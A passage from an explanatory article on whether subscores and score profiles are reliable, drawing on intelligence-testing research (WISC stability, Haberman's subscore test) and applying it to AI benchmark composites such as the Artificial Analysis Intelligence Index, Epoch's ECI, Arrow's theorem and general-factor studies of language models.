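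*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that human abilities form a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, but Horn never accepted the general factor. Factor analysis works on any group of test-takers, including language models, but models' abilities need not be arranged the way people's are.

The Wechsler tests, the most widely used individual intelligence tests, report scores at several of these levels. The third edition of the children's test (WISC-III) has ten required subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks, which combine into a verbal IQ, a performance IQ (for mostly non-verbal tasks) and a full-scale IQ. Extra subtests allow four index scores for broad abilities. The fifth edition, from 2014, has five index scores: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory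 and processing speed. A psychologist therefore gets both a composite score and a profile from one sitting, and has to decide how much weight to give the profile.

### Strengths and weaknesses that do not last

Many psychologists have given a lot of weight to individual subtest scores. In the usual method, the psychologist averages a child's subtest scores and marks any subtest far above or below that average as a strength or weakness. The psychologist then looks for an ability that several of the high or low subtests might share. A child who does badly at both arithmetic and repeating digits, for example, may have trouble paying attention. The psychologist recommends teaching methods to suit. If the subtest scores are very uneven, manuals advise setting the full-scale IQ aside.

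*Just Say No to Subtest Analysis* (McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting, 1990) recommended that psychologists interpret only the full-scale IQ, not the separate subtest scores. Part of its case was that subtracting a child's own average from each subtest score removes most of what the subtests have in common, which is also much of what they measure reliably. Error then makes up a larger share of what is left.

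If the patterns reflect lasting features of a child, they should show up again at a second testing. Watkins and Canivez (2004), in *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*, collected the records of 579 pupils whom school psychologists had tested twice, on average 2.8 years apart. Following a leading manual's rules exactly, they classed each pupil as strong, weak or average on 66 supposed abilities, of which 12 came from single subtests and 54 from combinations. They then measured how well the two occasions agreed, using a statistic called kappa:

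kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a test is given twice, and each time it labels 80 per cent of pupils average on some ability, 10 per cent strong and 10 per cent weak. If the labels were assigned at random in these proportions, the two results would match for 66 per cent of pupils (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 66 per cent, which may seem high, is therefore no better than chance and gives a kappa of 0.

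The median kappa was 0.02 for the single subtests and −0.01 for the combinations, so strengths and weaknesses recurred about as often as they would by chance. The highest of the 66 values was 0.14, far below the 0.40 that Watkins and Canivez treat as the minimum for clinical use. Yet the average pupil had six or seven strengths and weaknesses at each testing, so a psychologist looking for a pattern would nearly always have found one.

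The same pupils' overall results were much more stable. Kappa was 0.52 for whether a pupil's full-scale IQ fell on the same side of 70 both times, and 0.75 for the diagnosis of a learning disability. Earlier studies by Watkins and Canivez had also found the verbal and performance IQs stable over about three years. But the gap between those two IQs was unstable, with a kappa of 0.02 even for gaps of 19 points or more.

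Nearly all of these pupils were in special education, and the psychologists who supplied the records were volunteers, so the sample is not typical of children in general. The sampling probably does not explain the result, because McDermott and others had found near-chance agreement in 1992, using the previous edition of the test, in a group that included 303 randomly selected children.

Subtest patterns have also added little to predictions of school achievement. Watkins and Glutting reported in 2000 that the average level of a child's WISC-III scores accounted for most of the predictive power, and that the scatter among them added nothing. The shape of the profile explained a further 5 to 8 per cent of the variation in achievement. Some of that was unsurprising, since children with relatively low arithmetic scores did worse in mathematics.

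### The reliability of a difference

Two stable scores can have an unstable gap because of the way errors combine. For two tests x and y whose scores are equally spread out,

reliability of the difference = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests, and r_xy is the correlation between them. When a psychologist subtracts one score from the other, whatever the two abilities share cancels out, but the errors remain because they are independent. The more the abilities share, the smaller the real difference between them, and the more of the score difference comes from error.

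If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90, which is very good, and they correlate at 0.75, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.60. If they correlate at 0.30, the reliability of the difference is 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86.

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
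| 0.90 | 0 |

In the last row, the tests correlate as highly as their measurement error allows, so they measure the same thing and every difference between their scores is noise.

On the IQ scale, the typical error in the difference between two such scores is 15 × √(0.1 + 0.1), or 6.7 points, however strongly the scores are correlated. A child whose two abilities are equal will show a gap of 11 points or more about one time in ten. Ten subtests make 45 pairs, so anyone who compares them all should expect to find some large gaps caused only by measurement error.

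The correlation does affect how much of an observed gap is likely to be real. If the average score is the same on both tests, the best estimate of the true gap is the observed gap multiplied by the reliability of the difference. For an observed gap of 10 points, that estimate is 6 points when the tests correlate at 0.75 and 8.6 points when they correlate at 0.30. The same formula applies to a language model's profile, so how far a buyer can trust a gap between the code and contracts columns depends on how closely those two scores correlate across models and how reliable each score is.

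Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, showed a similar limit on how much a subscore can improve a forecast that already uses the total. The extra share of the outcome's variation that the subscore explains cannot exceed the reliability of the part of the subscore that the total does not predict. If that part is mostly noise, the subscore cannot much improve the forecast of any outcome.

### Haberman's test

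Exam boards also have to decide whether to report separate scores, because candidates and schools ask for scores on each part of an exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, argued that a subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates the candidate's true subscore more accurately than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the candidate would get over many equivalent versions of that part.

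A test's total score can be a better guide to a person's ability in one part of the test than the score on that part, because the total includes many more questions and so has less noise. When the parts measure closely related abilities, the reduction in noise matters more than the fact that most of the questions are about something else.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an example from an American exam for prospective primary-school teachers. It has four parts with 30 questions each. An imaginary candidate gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. The two estimates of the candidate's true mathematics score are

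from the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

Both formulas start from the average and move only part of the way towards the candidate's result, because part of any unusual result is luck. The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics subscore. The 0.31 depends on the reliabilities and spreads of the scores and on how the parts correlate.

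Haberman judges which method does better over all candidates by comparing each with a baseline that gives everybody the average. The statistic is the proportion of the baseline's mean squared error that the method removes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for the observed subscore it equals the reliability.

| Part of the exam | Estimating from the subscore | Estimating from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
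| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score passes. The board can better judge how much science a candidate knows from the total score than from the science score.

The result for language arts is nearly a tie, and a different group of candidates might have reversed it. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method does not account for this sampling variability, and discusses Sinharay's proposal to add statistical tests. Several thousand people took this exam, and the uncertainty would be much greater in a study of a few dozen language models.

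When subscores are based on few questions, the differences between them often do not recur on a matched test. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions from one exam into three matched forms, with ten questions per subject on each. On the first form, 384 candidates got 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, so a tutor would have told them to work on their science. On each of the other two forms, only 68 per cent of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates got 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, and only about half did better in science on another form. Subscores this short are in use, and one state's report to pupils gave seven, each based on five questions.

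### How often subscores pass

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied Haberman's test to 25 exams in use. Sixteen had no subscore that passed, although several of them reported subscores anyway. In the other nine, which each averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some subscores passed.

Sinharay also ran simulations, in which a subscore needed roughly 20 questions to be worth reporting, and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after Spearman's correction for measurement error. Two subscores that each have a reliability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.60 would be just over that limit, because their corrected correlation is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86.

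Experts can be wrong about how many abilities a test measures. A committee identified seven skill areas for iSkills, a test of using information and computers, but factor analysis found only one factor, and the test now has a single overall score. Sinharay and colleagues examined a basic skills exam that reported six subscores. In their eigenvalue analysis, which counts each subscore as one unit of variation, the first factor accounted for 4.3 of the 6 units, or 72 per cent, and none of the others reached 0.5.

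Other tests do measure several things. *Reporting Subscores from College Admission Tests* (Lyrén, 2009) found that the verbal and quantitative section scores on Sweden's university admission test added information to the total, as did the individual subtest scores. In a trial version of a North Carolina test of computer skills, three of four subscores did too. Whether a profile is worth having therefore depends on the test, and exam boards can check this with data they already hold.

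AI testers could meet Sinharay's first condition, having enough questions for each ability, more easily than exam boards can. Pupils get tired and have other lessons, while a model can answer hundreds of questions per ability if someone pays for it. But asking more questions will not make two abilities more distinct.

### The rule in the testing Standards

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional guidelines for testing in the United States. AERA, APA and NCME, the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, have published them jointly since 1966. If a test's developer suggests interpreting "subscores, score differences, or profiles", Standard 1.14 of the 2014 edition requires a rationale and relevant evidence for doing so.

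The official comment on the rule is more demanding and states that developers should show that each score is reliable and distinct from the others. Evidence that supports two scores separately does not automatically support conclusions about the difference between them. For example, a publisher could have good evidence for a verbal score and a non-verbal score but none for interpreting the gap between them.

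The same standard also requires anyone who combines scores into a composite to explain why the scores belong together and how the weights were chosen. The publisher of a headline score therefore has as much to justify as the publisher of a profile. The next standard covers conclusions drawn from single questions or small groups of questions, and its comment asks publishers to discourage readers from overinterpreting them.

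Sinharay's survey shows that exam boards do not always follow the guidelines. A committee is now revising the guidelines. AERA announced the committee's members in June 2024, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting comments from their own members.

### The defence of profiles

One of the clinicians' answers to the critics is that a competent psychologist treats a subtest pattern as a hypothesis and checks it against schoolwork, observation and other tests. Alan Kaufman, who did much to popularise profile interpretation, wrote that a pattern with such support "becomes reliable by virtue of its cross-validation". This would be convincing if the checks were independent and could fail. Watkins and Canivez reply that, according to research on clinical judgement, psychologists are especially prone to error when they combine many kinds of evidence informally. A psychologist with six or seven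 patterns to choose from and a thick file on the child can usually find something that seems to confirm one of them.

Clinicians also object that a full-scale IQ can be misleading for a child whose abilities are uneven. For example, "about average" is a poor description of a child who scores 130 in verbal comprehension and 80 in processing speed. This is a good argument for reporting index scores, which combine several subtests and are more reliable than any one of them. It is a weaker argument for drawing conclusions from single subtests, which was the main target of the 1990 critique.

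Some evidence from outside the tests suggests that broad differences between scores can be real. Riccio and Hynd found that children with a smaller left planum temporale, a part of the brain involved in understanding language, tended to have a higher performance IQ than verbal IQ. This group finding does not make the gap a dependable guide to an individual child.

The best evidence for profiles comes from long-term forecasts. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* says that specific abilities can refine these forecasts. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 very able people who had taken the SAT, the American college admission test, by the age of 13. Their combined scores helped predict how much they would achieve over about the next 25 years, and the difference between their mathematics and verbal scores helped predict the field, such as whether they would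 publish a novel or obtain a patent. A difference score can therefore be useful when both tests are long and the outcome depends on the kind of ability as well as the amount.

Haberman's test checks how accurately a subscore measures its own part of the exam, but a university may care more about whether subscores help predict grades. *Criterion‐Related Validity* describes a way to check this by comparing how much of the variation in an outcome the separate scores explain with how much the total explains, and illustrates it with SAT data. Few exam boards have published such evidence. Sinharay and colleagues knew of only one study relating subscores to an outside criterion, an unpublished 1981 analysis. It found that subscores on a graduate admission test in psychology were related most strongly to the number of courses candidates had taken in the relevant subjects.

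Designers of diagnostic tests largely accept the statistical criticism and conclude that the tests need to change. Most weak subscores come from exams whose makers wanted to measure one overall skill and divided up the results later, often because clients asked for more detail. By contrast, one well-known personality questionnaire has 30 scales with only eight questions each, but their average reliability is 0.75 because each scale covers a narrow trait. Mathematics is broader, including algebra, geometry and reading charts, so a mathematics subscore needs many more questions.

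Some of these designers replace subscores with a statistical model called a diagnostic model. They label every question with the skills it requires. Adding 1/2 and 1/3, for instance, might require finding a common denominator and adding numerators. The model uses each pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the pupil has. Teachers could act on those estimates much more readily than on a score of 12 out of 30. But Sinharay and colleagues found few demonstrations that the results are reliable and valid, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who uses such a model instead of a simpler one.

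Reporting categories such as "weak" and "strong" instead of numbers does not solve the problem either. Feinberg and von Davier had proposed such categories to guide teaching. In *A Note on the Use of Categorical Subscores*, Gorney and Sinharay compared the categories with candidates' true levels and with the results of equivalent tests, and found them often inaccurate or inconsistent.

A more successful remedy is to estimate each ability from the subscore and the total together. On the teachers' exam, this improved the estimates for all four parts, with values on Haberman's measure between 0.79 and 0.87. Sinharay found that these "augmented" subscores pass Haberman's test more often than ordinary ones. They are harder to explain, since a candidate's reading score depends partly on answers about science. They also move an uneven candidate's scores closer to that candidate's own average. The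 imaginary candidate with 12 in mathematics gets an augmented score of 14.4, which is the better estimate for most people with those results but too high for someone whose mathematics really is that weak.

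## How many test results are combined into one number

AI test results are harder to combine than exam marks because they come in different units, the tests become too easy within months, and few models have taken all of them. Two well-known composites use different methods. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs each model on the same nine tests and takes a weighted average. Epoch AI collects whatever results exist, including some from its own runs, and fits an item response model to them.

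### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October. Four kinds of work count for a quarter each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which documents the method, lists these components:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Completes office projects and hands in files | 91 | 15% |
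| | AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks at a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks at a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
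| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without making up answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

CritPt and HLE-Diamond have equal weights but very different lengths, so one physics problem moves the total as much as 25 HLE questions.

Most of these scores are percentages and can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which must be converted first by subtracting 500 and dividing the result by 2,000 (Raschka, 2026). The top rating at launch, 1,812, becomes 0.656, or 65.6 on a scale of 100. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to the converted test score and 0.75 to the index. A smaller divisor would make the same lead count for more.

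Raschka also works out category scores. Mistral Large 4 gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tests, and its total is 26.0. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at launch, had a total of 58 and a science score of about 60 (0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61). Mistral's model has nearly half Opus's total but less than a quarter of its science score.

Version 5 of the index added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. It dropped GDPval-AA (knowledge work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts). Artificial Analysis also revised three tests, partly to make them harder. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71 per cent on the full set but 50 per cent on the 40 that the index counts.

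Changes like these affect the gaps between models as well as their scores. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis put the gap at 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open although its weights had not yet been released. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20. A chart that joined version 4.3 scores to version 5 scores would show open-weight models suddenly falling further behind, although much of the change came from the tests.

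That is why Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index on the same day. It uses item response theory to estimate the index on a scale meant to stay the same over time, "so models released years apart can be compared". The trend charts in its *AI Trends* use the Progress Index to track the cost of reaching a given level of capability, which makes sense only if that level is the same in August as in November. The Intelligence Index is for comparing current models on current work, and Artificial Analysis can replace its tests without preserving the old scale.

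### How weights decide the order

The ranking of Models A and B from the first section depends on the weight given to each task. With weights of 40, 10, 25 and 25 per cent on code, contracts, translation and email, A scores 69 and B scores 60. Swapping the weights for code and contracts lowers A to 51 and leaves B at 60. The first set of weights is reasonable for a software company and the second for a law firm. Nobody can determine from the scores which set is right for a general index, because the weights depend on what someone wants from a model.

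Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indexes for particular fields, built largely from the same tests but with different weights. The Legal Index gives no weight to coding and 45 per cent to AA-Omniscience, made up of 30 per cent for legal knowledge and 15 per cent for not inventing cases or statutes. AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5 per cent in the Legal Index and 35 per cent in the index for strategy and operations. The weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. Frequency is a sensible starting point, but a less frequent task can matter more. A lawyer may cite cases less often than they write emails, yet one invented citation can harm them far more than ten clumsy emails.

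Modest changes in the weights could change which model ranks first in the index. When version 5 came out, Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus led by 4 points on FrontierCode, and Astra led by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each percentage point of weight moved from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science reduces Opus's overall lead by 0.08 points, so moving about 12 percentage points would produce a tie.

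A test's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15 per cent of the total. Opus beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best models with released weights, by 46 to 28 on FrontierCode and by 59 to 13 on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode therefore contributes 2.7 points to the 26-point gap between their totals, and Terminal-Bench-Science contributes 6.9. A tester could give both tests the same spread by dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation. But the standard deviation depends on which models are in the table, so adding a model could change the order of two others.

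### How Epoch AI fits one scale to many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Its formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, written as a in the earlier formula. σ(x) is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Each model has one C for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one D and one α for all models. Software looks for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the recorded scores.

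To get from a score back to a distance, we reverse the formula:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose that α is 1 and that two models score 88 and 27 per cent on the same benchmark. The first model's capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty. The second's is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the models are 3 units apart. If α were 0.5, the same scores would put them 6 units apart, because a given difference in scores reflects a larger difference in capability when the benchmark's slope is shallower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks of equal difficulty. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks.

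The formula also allows for missing results. Epoch does not fill them in, and the software uses only the scores that exist. Take three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 50% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, Y's score of 88 per cent on it gives Y a capability of 2. Y's 27 per cent on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty 1 unit above Y's capability, at 3. X has a capability of 1 and Z has a capability of 3, so Z is 2 units ahead of X although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on Y. If Y's training data included the easy benchmark's answers, Y's score there would be too high, the hard benchmark would look harder than it is, and Z's capability would be overestimated. In practice, many models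 have taken both benchmarks in each pair, so one bad result distorts the comparison less.

Developers can leave out tests on which a model did badly, so missing results are not a random sample. Epoch AI acknowledges this and adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which it reports whatever the outcome. It also excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent give little information about how far a model's ability is from a benchmark's difficulty.

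No finite capability gives a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9 per cent. With a slope of 1, a score of 99.9 per cent implies a capability 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent implies 4.6 units. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results.

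The ECI switched to a Bayesian method in 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The software now produces a range of plausible values for each C, D and α instead of one best value. For each language model, Epoch publishes the average and an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing the model's capability if the formula is right.

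Like other item response scales, the ECI has an arbitrary zero. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, 24 points above GPT-5. ECI scores are not normed against a reference group, as IQs are, so a score of 130 does not mean the top 2 per cent. Epoch describes the scale as linear, but that does not settle whether equal intervals on it represent equal gains in ability.

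The scores still depend on human judgement about which benchmarks to include. If Epoch's collection had three coding benchmarks for every one on contracts, the fit would tend to place Model A above Model B. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale to measure the price of AI at constant quality, and found that the price was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 per cent. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the agreement was 0.998), but it moved the annual price change by 0.49 log points. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters to anyone who uses the distances between models in further calculations, though readers can largely ignore it if they only want to know which model is ahead.

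### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule could combine results without such sensitivity to choices. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, for rules that combine rankings, there is a limit. Arrow was writing about voters and candidates, but tests that rank models pose the same problem. A good rule might be expected to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of test rankings.
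- It always produces a consistent order, in which a model that beats a second, which beats a third, also beats the third.
- If every test puts one model above another, the final order does too.
- No single test decides the order regardless of the rest.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models are in the table.

With at least two tests and three models, no rule can meet all five.

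Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both main kinds of failure in real data. They used HELM's results for MMLU, in which 23 older models answer questions on 57 subjects, and treated accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. On formal logic, three of the models came out like this:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
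| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles using accuracy and efficiency measures and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the fifth condition. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. This lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, which put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude overall even though neither model had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

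A weighted average of scores avoids this problem, because adding Llama-2 to a table would not change any other model's average. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models on each test, whereas an average also uses the size of the differences. But averaging requires the tester to assume that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another. Models A and B tie on average percentage. If we first convert their scores to log-odds, the units behind the ECI, A averages 0.54 and B 0.41, so A wins. The conversion changes the overall result even though it preserves the order of the models on every test. Averaging therefore needs a common scale on which differences between scores are meaningful. Converting Briefcase's Elo ratings using the constants 500 and 2,000 is one small attempt to create such a scale.

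The fifth condition can also fail less obviously. An Elo rating depends on which opponents a model has faced, so Artificial Analysis freezes the ratings it uses in the official total, Raschka notes. Epoch refits all its values together whenever new data arrive. It warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own results have not changed, so two closely matched models could swap places because of results for a third.

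### When tests agree and when they do not

Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to study multi-task benchmarks and identified a trade-off between the diversity of the tasks and the stability of the ranking. When all the tasks rank the models in the same order, any sensible rule for combining the results will give that order, and adding a model will not change the order of the others. The extra tasks then add little information. Tasks that disagree show that models have different strengths, but they also make the overall order sensitive to details that should not matter. Index designers who want broad coverage therefore have to accept some instability.

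Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of rankings, but real results follow patterns, and some patterns guarantee that majority voting will meet the other four conditions. In one, the models can be arranged along a line, for instance from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In another, any set of models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks all of one group above all of the other. In a third, any two measures order at most one pair of models differently.

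At least one of the three patterns held across all 57 subjects in 46.5 per cent of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures checked from HELM. Any one of the patterns guarantees that majority voting will give a consistent order, but voting can also give one without them. Overall, it gave a consistent order in 94 per cent of nearly 200,000 individual cases, compared with 67 per cent expected from random rankings.

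Majority voting gave a consistent order more often when the measures were nearly duplicates, which fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, which differ mainly in how strictly they match the wording of an answer. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so 81 per cent of the time. The study compared accuracy with speed and length, not different kinds of work, so it does not show how often coding, legal and translation tests would produce cycles.

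When the models have no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Customers can then choose from it according to their own priorities. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems. Forty datasets gave a full ranking, another 21 had one model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist shorter than the full table.

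### Users with different preferences

The same difficulty arises when people rank the models. On LMArena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. The method assumes that this chance is the same for all users.

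*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that two populations can produce the same leaderboard from pairwise votes even when its top models suit one population much less well. In the paper's example, 60 per cent of users in the first population rank six models in alphabetical order, from a to f, and 40 per cent rank them in exactly the reverse order. Opinions in the second population are more mixed, but everybody's favourite is a, b or c. Each pair of models splits the vote the same way in both populations, so the leaderboards are identical, with a, b and c on top. The top three therefore include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the three models that 40 per cent of users in the first population like least.

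More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two populations, because both produce the same results for every pair. The site would have to ask each user about several pairs to find out which preferences occur together.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models meets it if, for every model left off, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For three models the limit is a third, so a list of a, b and c fails in the first population, where 40 per cent prefer f to all three. Their method builds a ranking whose top k models approximately meet this standard for every k. The guarantee they prove for a single list is loose, because it allows a dissatisfied group about 16 times larger than the standard does, so it rules out nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method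 did much better than its guarantee, while the usual ranking sometimes violated the standard.

A ranking like this makes it more likely that each large group of users will find a suitable model near the top, but a lawyer still can't tell from it which of the top models is best for legal work.

### The case for a composite

Despite these problems, a composite can do several things that a table of separate scores cannot. First, it can compare models that have taken different tests. A table would have gaps wherever a model had no result, but the ECI can place Models X and Z on one scale as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI points out that the ECI also avoids the expense of running every model on every benchmark, because it mostly combines existing data.

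Averaging also reduces noise. A model that scores 60 per cent on CritPt's 40 problems has a sampling error of nearly 8 points on that test. If each of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index had an independent error of 5 points, the total would have an error of about 1.8 points under the version 5 weights. That is small enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mistral Large 4, but not from GPT-6 Astra, which scored one point lower than Opus 5.5. Averaging does not remove errors that push most of the tests in the same direction, such as those caused by widespread contamination.

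A composite built on an item response model can also outlast its component tests, so it can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down over many years. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. A single long series like this is more useful than forty short ones to governments and researchers watching for a sudden acceleration.

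Finally, one number is easy to read. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index "may not apply directly to every use case", but is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison. A buyer choosing among a hundred models cannot study every profile, and can reasonably use a composite to rule out most of them. But this can also rule out a model that is strong at the one task the buyer needs. If Model A's 90 were for contracts and it scored 20 on each of the other three tasks, its average would be 37.5, and a law firm that considered only models above 50 would miss it.

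## How much a single number leaves out

A composite score loses little information if models that are good at one kind of task are nearly always good at the others. In 2023, some AI safety writers argued that AI had nothing like the general factor in human test scores, and therefore no IQ. A person's arithmetic score helps predict their vocabulary, but AI seemed to acquire abilities in no sensible order. Programs beat the best human chess players decades before any program could write a decent essay. The language models of 2023 wrote rhyming poems but miscounted the letter i in "inconspicuous", and developers often could not predict what a larger model would be able to do.

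These are good reasons not to interpret a model's score as if a person had earned it. But they do not rule out a general factor, which depends on how test-takers differ from one another. If the models that write the best poems also make the fewest counting mistakes, there is a general factor among models, even if all of them count worse than a child.

The first factor studies of language models disagreed about the number of dimensions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) lists them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for factor analysis, so Burnell and colleagues checked the result with a Bayesian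 version of the method.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a single general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, attributes about 66 per cent of the variation to this factor, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute 85 per cent to it. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

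### One large dimension

Many of the newer studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among models as one number can. If all the tests correlate equally, this first component captures

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

where k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two of them. Twelve unrelated tests give a share of 1/12, or 8 per cent. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.45 give about 50 per cent, in the middle of the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer describes as typical of human test batteries. At a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81 per cent.

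Chance alone produces some components, so researchers generate random tables of the same size. They keep only the components that are larger than 95 per cent of their random counterparts, a check called parallel analysis.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used results that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026 for 421 model configurations, each a single model at one effort setting. Of these configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve tests. The tests correlated at 0.79 on average, and the first component captured 79 per cent of the variation. Its size was 9.53 units out of 12, above the cut-off of 1.79 from the random tables, and no other component passed.

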